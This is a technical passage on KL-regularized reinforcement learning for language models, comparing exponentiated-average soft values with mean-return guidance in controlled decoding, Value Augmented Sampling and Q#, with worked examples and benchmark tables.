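Overvaluing luck matters most when an agent has to choose between a gamble and a safer option. Suppose the reference policy picks the lottery or a sure reward of 0.25 with equal probability, still with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Policy | How often it picks the lottery | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.15 |
| Soft-optimal policy (true values) | 12% | 0.23 |
| Policy using the exponentiated averages | 99% | 0.05 |

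The policy based on the exponentiated averages earns a third of what the reference policy earns and also incurs a KL penalty.

Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, uses a similar "jackpot" problem to show that the exact posterior is also hard to learn. One action leads with probability $q$ to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and otherwise to a state that gives no reward. The other action leads to a state that always gives a reward of 1/4 per step. Liu discounts rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, which gives an effective horizon of $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

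Suppose one world has no jackpot ($q = 0$) and another has $q = e^{-H/(2\beta)}$, which is about one in nine million at $H/\beta = 32$. The exact posterior nearly always gambles if the jackpot exists and nearly always plays safe if it doesn't, so a learner has to find out which world it is in. With up to $e^{H/(2\beta)}/3$ samples of each action, here almost three million, the chance of having seen a jackpot is at most a third. Liu proves that any estimate of the posterior's gambling probability is then off by at least 0.3 on average in one of the two worlds. The number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially in $H/\beta$. The true soft-optimal policy's gambling probability differs by less than one in a million between the two worlds, so it doesn't matter whether the learner has seen the jackpot.

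In Liu's simulations, with $H/\beta$ up to 20, the estimate of the exact posterior remained inaccurate until the sample size reached the order of $e^{H/(2\beta)}$. For the soft-optimal policy, eight samples per state and action brought the error below 0.1.

Liu also settles how many samples the soft-optimal policy needs in general. With $K$ state-action pairs, coming within $\epsilon$ of the optimal soft value takes about

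$$\frac{K H^3}{\epsilon \max\{\epsilon, \beta\}}$$

samples, up to logarithmic factors, and for small enough $\epsilon$ no algorithm can do better. Once $\epsilon$ is below $\beta$, ten times the precision costs ten times the samples, compared with a hundred times in reinforcement learning without a penalty. These results assume a finite table of states, known rewards and a simulator that the learner can query at any state. A language model has so many possible prefixes that $K$ makes the formula useless as a sample count. The contrast between polynomial and exponential is the part worth carrying over, and it concerns luck only: a rare success that the policy could bring about does belong in the soft value, however hard it is to sample.

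### Tools, users and other agents

An agent that works over several turns receives text it didn't write, and the identity holds only if the agent's own tokens determine that text, or at least the parts of it that affect the return. A code interpreter running a program with no random inputs meets this condition, as does a search engine over a fixed collection of documents. A live website, a human user or another sampled language model usually doesn't.

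Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, isolate the extra term that random replies introduce. For a trajectory whose only reward comes at the end,

$$\text{return} - V^{\star}(s_1) = \beta \sum_t \log\frac{\pi^{\star}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \sum_t \Big(V^{\star}(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\star}(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big]\Big).$$

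The last sum measures how much better the replies turned out than the agent could have expected. In the lottery, a winning rollout's return exceeds the soft value by 0.95, and this sum accounts for the whole difference because the optimal policy and the reference policy generate the same tokens. A training method that drops the sum attributes the win to the tokens. Xiong and colleagues drop it, which is legitimate for their agents because the code determines what the interpreter returns. They warn that the same loss is biased for conversations with a person or another model. For those cases, they suggest learning a value network from the general Bellman equations and using it to estimate the sum, but they leave this to future work.

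*KARL* (2026) applies the exponentiated average to agents that answer questions by searching document collections over many steps. It samples a group of complete rollouts per question from the reference model, computes $\hat V^{\star}$ from their rewards, and trains the agent on the difference between each reward and $\hat V^{\star}$. The method comes from *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), where the model writes the whole response itself. *KARL* adapts it by leaving retrieved text out of the log-probabilities, so the training loss doesn't treat the documents as the agent's own words. The paper doesn't correct for randomness in the rewards, but it probably doesn't need to, because the search tool runs on an index prepared in advance and the same query should return the same documents. On the live web, the same query could return different documents, so the method would lack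 this protection.

*KARL* departs from the identity in how it trains on long rollouts. When a rollout grows too long, the agent summarises its history, and training splits the rollout into segments at those points. Every segment's target is the whole rollout's reward minus $\hat V^{\star}$ at the original question. Under the identity, each segment's target would be the soft value at its end minus the soft value at its start, and these differences would add up to the target for the whole rollout. In *KARL*, the targets for a rollout of five segments add up to five times that amount. The paper justifies the split by the memory it saves on very long rollouts.

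According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), deterministic environments, where tool replies are not random, cover most practical training with automatically checked rewards, such as maths with symbolic verifiers and code with deterministic tests. For other environments, the paper writes each tool reply as a fixed function of random noise. Computing the exponentiated average for each fixed setting of the noise and then taking a plain average of the results does not, in general, restore the identity.

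That gives the lottery its correct value of 0.05, but it still overestimates in general, because each of those values is for a policy that knows the noise in advance. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) derives the corresponding upper bound for planners that treat a random environment as deterministic in hindsight. For example, suppose an agent has to guess a coin toss. If the outcome is fixed in advance, the soft value at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.93 whichever way the coin lands, but the true value is 0.5.

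A correct estimate has to take exponentiated averages over the agent's choices and plain averages over the replies, in the order the choices and replies occur. For one tool call, this requires sampling several replies to the same query, estimating the soft value after each, and averaging those values before exponentiating. With more calls the samples nest, so ten replies at each of three calls produce a thousand branches for one plan of action. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents on changing websites, keeps the average over next states throughout its theory and so does not derive a single average over rollouts.

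### Noisy graders

A grader can introduce randomness even when every transition is deterministic. If it gives the same response $y$ different scores on different occasions, the objective depends on those scores only through their mean, $\bar r(y)$. Liu's *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) allows the observed rewards to vary and includes only their mean in $Q^{\star}$. The average to compute is therefore $\mathbb{E}[\exp(\bar r(y)/\beta)]$, and exponentiating individual scores before averaging gives a larger value.

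Suppose the reference model never solves a problem, but the grader passes any wrong answer with probability 0.02. The true soft value is 0.02. At $\beta = 0.1$, exponentiating one score per response gives 0.61, while averaging ten independent scores per response before exponentiating gives 0.034. Averaging $m$ independent scores reduces the error as much as multiplying $\beta$ by $m$ would, so a small $\beta$ calls for more scores per response.

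Repeated grading does not correct consistent mistakes. If the grader always passes the same 2% of wrong answers, 0.61 is the true soft value of the objective, because a policy can learn to write those answers. The identity holds in that case, and the error is in the reward.

If the grader's scores have Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, exponentiating single scores adds $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ to a response's effective reward. If the variance is the same for every response, this raises all values equally and leaves the policy unchanged. If the variance differs between responses, the policy shifts towards those for which the grader's scores are noisier.

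### Discounting, a constant β and the reference policy's support

Discounting breaks the identity because it shrinks later penalties along with later rewards. If one forced step is added before the puzzle and $\gamma = 0.9$, the true soft value is $0.9 \times 0.70 = 0.63$, but the exponentiated average of the discounted return is 0.60. As Levine notes, a discount is equivalent to a chance of $1-\gamma$ at each step that the episode ends. Rollouts that stop at random in this way give 0.69, because the exponentiated average also gives extra weight to those that happen to survive. The identity holds when $\gamma = 1$, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that the penalties at individual states then amount to a single KL penalty on whole trajectories. Discounting only the rewards also preserves the identity, because it just redefines the return.

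The penalty weight has to be the same at every step for a related reason. If a first choice carries weight $\beta_1$ and a second carries $\beta_2$, the soft value is

$$V^{\star} = \beta_1 \log \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[e^{\text{return}/\beta_2}]\big)^{\beta_2/\beta_1}\Big],$$

where the inner average runs over the second choice and the outer one over the first. The two merge into one average over rollouts only if $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. *KARL* has a different mismatch: it uses one $\beta$ to estimate $\hat V^{\star}$ and another in the training loss, so the value it subtracts belongs to a differently weighted objective.

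The reference policy must also give positive probability to every response the value is meant to include. The identity still holds if some responses have probability zero, because the infinite penalty also excludes them from the optimum. But it can fail when the rollouts come from a different distribution than the one in the penalty. Many samplers discard unlikely tokens, whereas a training penalty may use the model's full probabilities. If every solution to the puzzle passed through a token that the sampler discards, the exponentiated average over its rollouts would be 0, but the soft value under the full model would still be 0.70.

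## Controlled decoding and the reference model's mean return

When these conditions hold, the exponentiated average gives the exact weight for every candidate next token. Guided decoding applies such weights to a frozen model by multiplying its next-token probabilities at each step by a factor computed from a value estimate. Controlled decoding, one of the best-known guided decoding methods, computes this factor from the reference mean value instead of the optimal soft value. The difference is sometimes negligible, but it can make the decoder take the wrong branch.

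### The one-step objective

Suppose a policy $\pi$ chooses the next token after a prefix $s$, and the reference model then writes everything else. Mudgal and colleagues measure the gain from this single intervention by its advantage,

$$A(s;\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a) - V_{\text{ref}}(s),$$

which is zero if $\pi$ is the reference policy itself. At every prefix, controlled decoding uses the policy that maximises

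$$J_\lambda(s;\pi) = \lambda A(s;\pi) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad \lambda = 1/\beta.$$

This is the whole-response problem again, with tokens in place of responses and $Q_{\text{ref}}$ in place of the reward, so the solution has the same form:

$$\pi_{\text{CD}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{\lambda Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

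The policy that maximises the full objective has $Q^{\star}$ in the exponent. Mudgal and colleagues prove that their policy is the unique optimum of the one-step objective, and note that this tokenwise formulation is more restrictive than the sequence-level one used in most training.

To see what the restriction costs, add up the one-step objectives along a policy's own rollouts. Each step adds a $V_{\text{ref}}$ that the next step subtracts, which leaves

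$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t J_\lambda(s_t;\pi)\Big] = \lambda\big(J(\pi) - V_{\text{ref}}(s_1)\big),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the full objective. Maximising the sum would therefore give the true optimum. Controlled decoding instead maximises each term separately, ignoring that a token also determines which prefixes come next and how much a policy can gain there. It values each token as if guidance stopped immediately afterwards, although the decoder goes on guiding until the end.

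Copying the reference policy scores zero at every step, so each one-step maximum is at least zero. The same equation then implies that controlled decoding with exact mean values has a net return at least as high as the reference policy's mean return.

### Training the prefix scorer and using it

Estimating $Q_{\text{ref}}$ with fresh rollouts for every candidate token would be slow, so Mudgal and colleagues use two methods to train a network, the prefix scorer, to predict it.

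CD-FUDGE adapts a scheme that Yang and Klein introduced in *FUDGE* (2021). It samples a response from the reference model and trains the scorer with squared error to predict the final reward from every prefix of that response. The reward of one response is a noisy label, because the same prefix could have ended differently. But the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean reward given the prefix, so the noise averages out over many responses.

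CD-Q bootstraps from the scorer's predictions. Except at the end of a response, the target for a prefix is the scorer's current prediction one token later, averaged over all next tokens and weighted by the reference model's probabilities. The training text can come from any source, but each update needs the reference model's next-token probabilities. If the target were $\beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{V(s')/\beta}$ instead of the plain average, the same procedure would train the scorer toward the optimal soft value.

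At generation time, tokenwise sampling adds $\lambda$ times the score to each token's log-probability and samples from the result. Blockwise sampling draws $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens from the reference model, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats. Blockwise sampling uses only the ranking of the scores, so with 0/1 rewards the mean and the soft value would select the same blocks.

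The original experiments, first published in 2023, used small PaLM 2 models. When the reward was the logarithm of the response's length, blockwise CD-Q with $K = 6$ reached about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50, which samples 50 complete responses and keeps the best. Tokenwise control achieved a better trade-off between length and KL divergence than DPO and IPO, two methods that retrain the model on preferences. With a learned reward for helpfulness and harmlessness, tokenwise control improved little on these baselines. Blockwise control improved on them a lot but still fell short of best-of-$K$, as it did on summaries.

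Errors in the scorers may account for part of this shortfall. They matched the human preference on about 63% of held-out response pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the shortfall came from using the mean.

### Value Augmented Sampling

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) arrived independently at the same weights in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*. They present the weights as the solution to a larger problem, maximising expected reward subject to a limit on the KL divergence from the reference model. Their proof starts from the sum of advantages above, then optimises the token probabilities at one step while holding everything else fixed. This omits a token's effect on later choices, so the result is again the one-step optimum. They state the assumption that the model needs only a small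 modification, and under that assumption the omitted effect is also small.

Their value network is separate from the language model and learns from a blend of final rewards and its own later predictions. At each step it scores only the $k$ most probable tokens, and all other tokens receive the average of those $k$ scores. The method needs next-token probabilities but no access to the model's weights. Han and colleagues used it on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, with a one-billion-parameter value network and $k = 5$. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3.5's success rate at calling a home-search tool rose from 62.8% to 84.5%.

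On summarisation, with GPT-4 as the judge, Value Augmented Sampling won about 60% of comparisons against PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. It won 49% against best-of-128 while using at most a sixth of the computation. Guiding decoding by the mean return can work well in practice, even though it does not solve the problem that Han and colleagues set.

### A tree where the mean picks the wrong branch

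Zhou and colleagues construct a small counterexample. The reference model first goes left or right. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the reference model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the two branches are equally likely and $\beta = 0.1$.

The mean values are 0.10 on the left and 0.05 on the right. Mean guidance gives the branches weights of $e^{1} = 2.72$ and $e^{0.5} = 1.65$, so it goes left 62% of the time. The soft values are 0.10 and 0.70, which give weights of 2.72 and 1,102, so the optimal policy goes left about 0.2% of the time.

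If controlled decoding goes right, its next choice is the last, so the mean value after that choice is simply the reward. It therefore gets the reward of 1 in 99.9% of cases, exactly as often as the optimal policy does. Its expected reward from the right branch is almost 1, but its first step uses a value of 0.05 for that branch. Overall, controlled decoding achieves 0.32 after the KL penalty, compared with 0.63 for the optimal policy and 0.075 for the reference policy.

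| β | Goes left: mean guidance | Goes left: optimum | Expected reward: mean guidance | Expected reward: optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 50% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 48% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 16% | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 62% | 0.2% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 73% | under 0.1% | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 99% | under 0.1% | 0.11 | 1.00 |

Under mean guidance, the expected reward peaks at about 0.47 near $\beta = 0.15$, then falls towards 0.1 as guidance gets stronger and the decoder settles on the left branch. Someone who tuned $\beta$ by trial and error would find that peak and might conclude that the reference model could do no better.

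Zhou and colleagues also use the tree to show that mean guidance can move further from the reference model than the optimal policy does and still get a lower reward. As $\beta$ goes to zero, mean guidance's KL divergence from the reference model approaches $\log(1/p_L)$, where $p_L$ is the reference model's probability of going left. They give $\log(1/p_R)$ for the optimal policy, but this covers only the choice of branch. Always reaching the reward of 1 adds $\log 20 \approx 3.0$ nats, so mean guidance moves further only if $p_L$ is less than a twentieth of $p_R$. For example, if the reference model goes left 1% of the time, mean guidance has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a reward of 0.1, while the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 3.0 nats and a reward of 1.

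### When the mean is a good stand-in

Above $\beta \approx 0.73$ both values rank the left branch first, and at $\beta = 1$ the two policies' probabilities differ by less than a percentage point. The expansion in $1/\beta$, whose leading correction to the mean is the variance divided by $2\beta$, explains why. The decoder divides values by $\beta$ before exponentiating them, and anything that all tokens share cancels when it normalises the probabilities. Between tokens $a$ and $b$, mean guidance therefore misstates the log-odds by roughly

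$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_a - \mathrm{Var}_b}{2\beta^2},$$

where the variances are those of the reference policy's return after each token.

The mean is a good substitute when the candidate tokens lead to similarly variable returns, or when differences in variance are small compared with $\beta^2$. Halving $\beta$ quadruples the error. In the tree, the variances are 0 and 0.0475, and using only the mean and variance terms, the ranking would change at $\beta \approx 0.48$. The true value is higher because a rare, large reward also has a large third moment, which enters the next term of the expansion.

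For returns between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma shows, without approximation, that the soft value exceeds the mean by at most $1/(8\beta)$. The error from mean guidance in the log-odds between two tokens is therefore at most $1/(8\beta^2)$, which is 0.125 at $\beta = 1$, 2 at $\beta = 0.25$ and 12.5 at $\beta = 0.1$.

Controlled decoding's value on the objective is never below the reference policy's mean return, so its total shortfall is also at most $1/(8\beta)$, however long the response. This bound is of limited use because at large $\beta$ the optimal policy gains little over the reference policy anyway, and at small $\beta$ the bound is loose.

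### Converting a success probability into the exact weight

With 0/1 rewards, a scorer trained to predict the mean is predicting the success probability $p$. Mean guidance weights a token by $e^{p/\beta}$, whereas by the earlier formula for 0/1 rewards the optimal policy weights it by

$$1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}.$$

Anyone with an accurate prefix scorer for a 0/1 reward can therefore sample from the exact optimal policy by changing one line of the decoder, without retraining the scorer.

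Yang and Klein use $p$ itself as the weight. Their method, *FUDGE*, generates text with a chosen attribute, such as formality. A binary classifier estimates from each prefix the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, and the decoder multiplies the next-token probabilities by that estimate. By Bayes' rule, an exact classifier would give the reference model's distribution conditioned on the attribute. Dividing the exact weight above by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is the same for all tokens, gives $p + (1-p)\,e^{-1/\beta}$. This tends to $p$ as $\beta$ goes to zero, so *FUDGE* is the small-$\beta$ limit of the optimal policy.

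In one test, models completed Shakespeare's closing couplets, and each completion had to have the right metre, rhyme and end a sentence. *FUDGE* met all three conditions in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for unguided GPT-2 Medium.

The table shows how many times more weight each rule gives to the better of two tokens at $\beta = 0.1$.

| Success probabilities of the two tokens | Exact weight | Weight p | Mean guidance |
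|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 9.6 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 and 0.30 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 12.2 |
| 0.50 and 0.90 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 54.6 |

All three rules rank the tokens in the same order, but mean guidance depends on the difference between the success probabilities, whereas the exact weight at small $\beta$ depends on their ratio. Mean guidance therefore shifts the token probabilities too little on hard problems, where every success probability is small, and too much on easy ones, where the reference model would probably have succeeded without guidance. The excessive shift on easy problems may help explain why Zhou and colleagues measured a much higher KL divergence for controlled decoding than for Q# on maths problems.

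The conversion also lets a user adjust the strength of guidance. Yang and Klein note that multiplying the classifier's logits by a constant would do this in *FUDGE*, but they decline because the result would no longer follow Bayes' rule. In the exact weight, $\beta$ sets the strength. The policy moves from the reference model at large $\beta$ to full conditioning at small $\beta$, and at each value it is optimal for the objective with that $\beta$.

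The safety method in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) could use the conversion directly. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues train a small classifier on a model's hidden states to predict $V$, the probability that the finished response will be safe. They give the optimal policy for whole responses but consider it intractable because its normalising constant is a sum over every possible response. However, their safety labels are 0 or 1, so the constant at any prefix is $1 - V + V e^{\lambda}$ and can be estimated from the classifier's output.

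With graded rewards, the mean alone doesn't determine the weight. One reward in the controlled decoding experiments was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that a response is helpful and harmless. At $\lambda = 1$, the exact weight for a token is the average of that probability over the reference model's completions. Mean guidance uses the exponential of the average logarithm, which is the geometric mean. If half the completions score 0.9 and half score 0.001, the average is 0.45 and the geometric mean is 0.03. Mean guidance would largely avoid this token, even though later guidance could steer away from the bad completions.

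### The case for the mean

For graded rewards, the mean return is much easier to estimate than the exponentiated average. A hundred rollouts determine the mean to within about a tenth of the returns' standard deviation. When returns are Gaussian and $\beta$ is small, the exponentiated average depends on returns too high to appear in a sample of that size.

Training is also simple. The regression target is the reward itself, which doesn't depend on $\beta$, so one scorer works at every guidance strength. A network that directly predicts the average of $\exp(\text{return}/\beta)$ is tied to a single $\beta$. Unlike soft values, means also add, so the mean of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their means. Han and colleagues use this to combine separately trained value networks at generation time, and Mudgal and colleagues do the same with scorers for helpfulness and length.

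When success is rare, scorer errors also distort the mean-guidance weight less than the exact weight. If a scorer predicts 0.01 for a token whose true success probability is 0.001, the exact weight at $\beta = 0.1$ becomes almost ten times too large, while the mean-guidance weight rises by only 9%. But mean guidance is also insensitive here to real differences in success probability, which weakens this argument for it.

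At higher success probabilities, mean guidance can also amplify errors. Einbinder and colleagues prove that value errors of up to $\eta$ can change its next-token distribution by up to $\tanh(\lambda\eta/2)$ in total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens. With $\lambda = 10$ and errors of up to 0.05, this maximum is 0.24. They propose dropping tokens whose predicted safety is below a threshold and keeping the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens unchanged.

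When they added noise to the value estimates, their filter gave safer responses than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. But they ran controlled decoding at $\lambda = 0.2$, where no token's weight can exceed another's by more than 22%. Even the strongest noise changed controlled decoding's safety rate by at most 1.5 percentage points, so this test mostly shows that guidance this weak has little effect, with or without noise.

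The mean return is the right value for a prefix when the reference model will finish the response. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the mean under the rollout policy as the best score for a prefix when a search commits to that prefix and returns one completion. Controlled decoding doesn't meet this condition because it also guides the rest of the response.

### What recent papers use, and what they call it

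*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes token-level guidance in a general form, the reference probability times an exponentiated score, and observes that methods differ mainly in how they define the score. Several papers from 2026 still use the reference model's mean return, under different names. Einbinder and colleagues call it the "value function". The survey of test-time scaling calls it the "continuation value" and writes it $Q^{\star}$, even though the definition contains no maximum over policies.

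*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) defines $Q^{\star}$ as the highest expected reward that any policy could reach without a KL penalty. Its proxy for $Q^{\star}$ is a network trained to predict the base model's mean return. For the right branch of the tree, $Q^{\star}$ is 1 and the proxy is 0.05, while the soft value at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.70. In two of the paper's four experimental setups, both with a Llama model, ordinary controlled decoding did not improve on the base model. The proxy could be part of the reason, but a poorly trained network would have the same effect.

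In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use $V^{\star}$ for a quantity that is further from the optimal soft value. Their network learns from the final rewards of responses in existing datasets, so even a perfect regression would give the mean return of whoever wrote those responses, not of the model it guides. They argue that labelling every prefix with the response's final reward is noisy, so they require only that the predictions match the reward on average over the response. This leaves the value of any single prefix undetermined, but it worked better in their tests. With Qwen3-1.7B, it raised the average reward on a set of general instructions to 5.5, compared with 3.1 for ordinary regression.

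The soft value does appear in newer work on decoding. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) distinguishes the unpenalised optimum, the reference model's mean and the regularised value. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) builds its decoder on a log-normaliser, called a potential or free energy, which is the exponentiated average when the paper's temperature exponent is 1. For image-generating diffusion models, *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) uses $V^{\star}$ for a "soft value function" that includes all future KL penalties. It uses costs instead of rewards, so its $V^{\star}$ is the optimal soft value with the sign reversed.

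## Q#: learning the reference model's return distribution

A scorer that predicts the mean return gives exact weights when rewards are 0 or 1, but graded rewards require more information. Q# supplies it by training a network to predict the whole distribution of returns that the reference policy would collect. Write $Z(s,a)$ for that distribution after prefix $s$ and next token $a$, and $\hat Z(s,a)$ for the network's prediction. At each step, the decoder samples from

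$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \hat Z(s,a)}\big[e^{z/\beta}\big].$$

If the prediction is correct, this is the optimal policy.

### The training loop

Zhou and colleagues train the network in rounds. In each round, they repeat the following steps many times:

1. Pick a random position and let the current guided policy write the response up to it.
2. Let the reference model write the rest.
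3. Score the finished response, and store the score as the label for every prefix from the switch onwards.

They then fit the network to all the data so far, and the new network defines the guided policy for the next round.

The final score is a valid label only after the switch, because the reference model generated everything that follows. From any point before the switch, the guided policy generated part of the continuation, so the score is not a sample of the reference model's return.

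For their maths experiments, Zhou and colleagues collected 16 samples per question and ran two rounds, the first with the reference model alone. For the second round, they retrained the network from scratch on the pooled data. They also dropped every question whose 16 answers were all right or all wrong, and this filter distorts the labels on hard questions. If the reference model solves a question 1% of the time, the question has about a 15% chance of surviving the filter, and its average success rate in the surviving data is about 7%. The network would therefore overestimate the chance of success. At small $\beta$ the overestimate may do little harm, because the weights depend on the ratio between two tokens' success probabilities, and an error that multiplies both by the same factor cancels.

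### A target that doesn't move

The reference policy is frozen, so the distribution of its returns from a given prefix is the same in every round of training, and only the mix of prefixes changes. In a method such as PPO, the value network instead predicts the return of the policy being trained, so its target changes with each policy update.

Q# also needs no bootstrapping. Every rollout runs to the end and gives a sample of the return, whereas the target in CD-Q contains the scorer's own prediction one token later, so prediction errors feed back into the targets. Bootstrapping is common in reinforcement learning because the value of an optimal policy normally depends on what that policy would do next, and the policy isn't known yet. The identity expresses the optimal soft value in terms of the reference policy, which is available from the start, so Q# can learn the value by supervised learning.

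The return distribution doesn't depend on $\beta$, so the decoder can compute the soft value at any $\beta$ from the same prediction. A network could also learn the average of $\exp(\text{return}/\beta)$ directly with a fixed target, but it would work only for the $\beta$ it was trained with. At $\beta = 0.1$, returns between 0 and 1 would also become targets between 1 and 22,026.

In practice, one network probably can't work equally well for every $\beta$. The guided policy that generates the training prefixes uses a particular $\beta$, and decoding with a much smaller one leads to prefixes that were rare in training.

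### Fitting the distribution

For 0/1 rewards, the network outputs an estimate $\hat p$ of the success probability, and training minimises the binary cross-entropy, $-r\log\hat p-(1-r)\log(1-\hat p)$, where $r$ is the observed reward. For graded rewards, Zhou and colleagues propose a histogram, in which the network assigns a probability to each of several bins. The loss is the negative log of the probability assigned to the bin containing the observed return. Minimising either loss is a form of maximum likelihood estimation.

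On a task with 0/1 rewards, Q# and a controlled decoding scorer both learn the reference model's chance of success. The two methods differ in their loss, their training prefixes, and how the decoder converts this chance into a weight.

The choice of loss matters most where success is rare. Predicting 0.01 instead of 0.001, as in the earlier example, makes the exact weight at $\beta = 0.1$ almost ten times too large. Squared error penalises this error no more than a prediction of 0.509 when the truth is 0.5, which changes the weight by less than 2%. Cross-entropy penalises the first error about 40 times as heavily as the second, so it directs training towards the errors that distort the weights most.

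A histogram adds error because it treats all returns in a bin as equal. With bins 0.1 wide, each represented by its midpoint, a return can be off by up to 0.05. At $\beta = 0.1$ this can change a token's weight by a factor of $e^{0.5} \approx 1.6$, so the bins have to be narrow compared with $\beta$. The original experiments all use 0/1 rewards, so they leave it unclear how well a histogram works with a language model.

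### Why the prefixes come from the guided policy

A network trained only on the reference model's responses can be wrong on the text that guidance produces, even if it is accurate on the reference model's own text. Suppose the reference model opens with a certain method in 1% of its solutions. With sixteen samples per question, the method will appear for only about one question in seven. If the method works well, guidance makes it common, and the decoder then relies on predictions for prefixes that were nearly absent from the training data.

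Zhou and colleagues take their remedy from DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm that trains a learner on the states it reaches itself. They collect data from states the guided policy reaches, but the reference model still generates the outcome from there. The controlled decoding and Value Augmented Sampling papers used fixed datasets without this correction.

### The cost of scoring every candidate token

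Guidance requires a value for every possible next token at each step. Zhou and colleagues tried two network designs. The "Q-type" network takes the prefix as input and outputs a prediction for every token in the vocabulary in one pass. The "V-type" network takes the prefix with one candidate token attached and outputs a single prediction, so evaluating the whole vocabulary would take many thousands of passes, one for each token.

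Q# reduces the computation needed for the V-type by scoring only the 20 tokens most likely under the reference model. In preliminary tests, this worked about as well as scoring every token. One extra pass through the network per generated token computes all 20 values together, with the attention mask changed so that each candidate can attend to the prefix but not to the other candidates.

That pass still processes 20 tokens. A transformer performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a 1B scorer needs about 40 billion operations per step, compared with 16 billion for an 8B reference model and 140 billion for a 70B one. Scoring therefore raises the total to about 3.5 times what the 8B model needs alone, but adds less than a third to the 70B model's total. The added delay can be proportionally smaller, because a machine that generates one response at a time spends much of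 its time reading weights from memory. The Q-type needs a twentieth as many operations as the V-type and was about one percentage point less accurate in the maths tests.

### Star graphs

A star graph consists of $d$ paths of equal length that start at a common centre. The prompt gives the edges, a start and a goal, and the model has to write the path from the start to the goal. Models trained by next-token prediction learn the shortcut of picking one of the centre's neighbours at random and following that path to its end. On new graphs this succeeds one time in $d$.

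Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 200,000 such graphs until they had the shortcut, then tried to remove it with five methods and another 200,000 graphs. REINFORCE updates the model from the rewards of its own samples. DPO and its variant RPO train on pairs of good and bad responses. Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *PITA*, list the accuracies in per cent:

| Method | 2 paths, length 5 | 5 paths, length 5 | 3 paths, length 8 |
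|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 49.9 | 19.8 | 33.2 |
| REINFORCE | 49.2 | 13.1 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 37.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RPO | 49.7 | 19.9 | 33.5 |
| Controlled decoding | 99.9 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Q# | 99.9 | 97.0 | 98.6 |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a shortcut is hard to train out of a transformer. Guidance leaves the original model unchanged and only has to correct one bad decision, the choice of the first node. The reference model already gives the correct node a probability of about $1/d$, so modestly reweighting its probabilities is enough.

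The experiment gives little evidence about soft values, because controlled decoding did at least as well as Q#. It also didn't test the training loop. The classifier learned from ready-made pairs, with the correct path labelled 1 and a shortcut path labelled 0, so the labels didn't reflect how often the reference model succeeds.

### Maths problems

The maths experiments do use the training loop. The reference models were Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the value network started from Llama 3.2 1B, and $\beta$ was 0.1. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains harder problems from school competitions. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a single response and the KL divergence from the reference model.

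| Benchmark and model | Reference | Controlled decoding | Q# | KL, controlled decoding | KL, Q# |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q# is only slightly more accurate than controlled decoding. The margin is 0.6 points on GSM8K, or about eight of the 1,319 test problems, and the equivalent of seven to eleven of the 500 problems on MATH. The results have no error bars, but Q# is ahead in all four rows, and remains ahead in all of them when the answer is chosen by a vote over eight responses.

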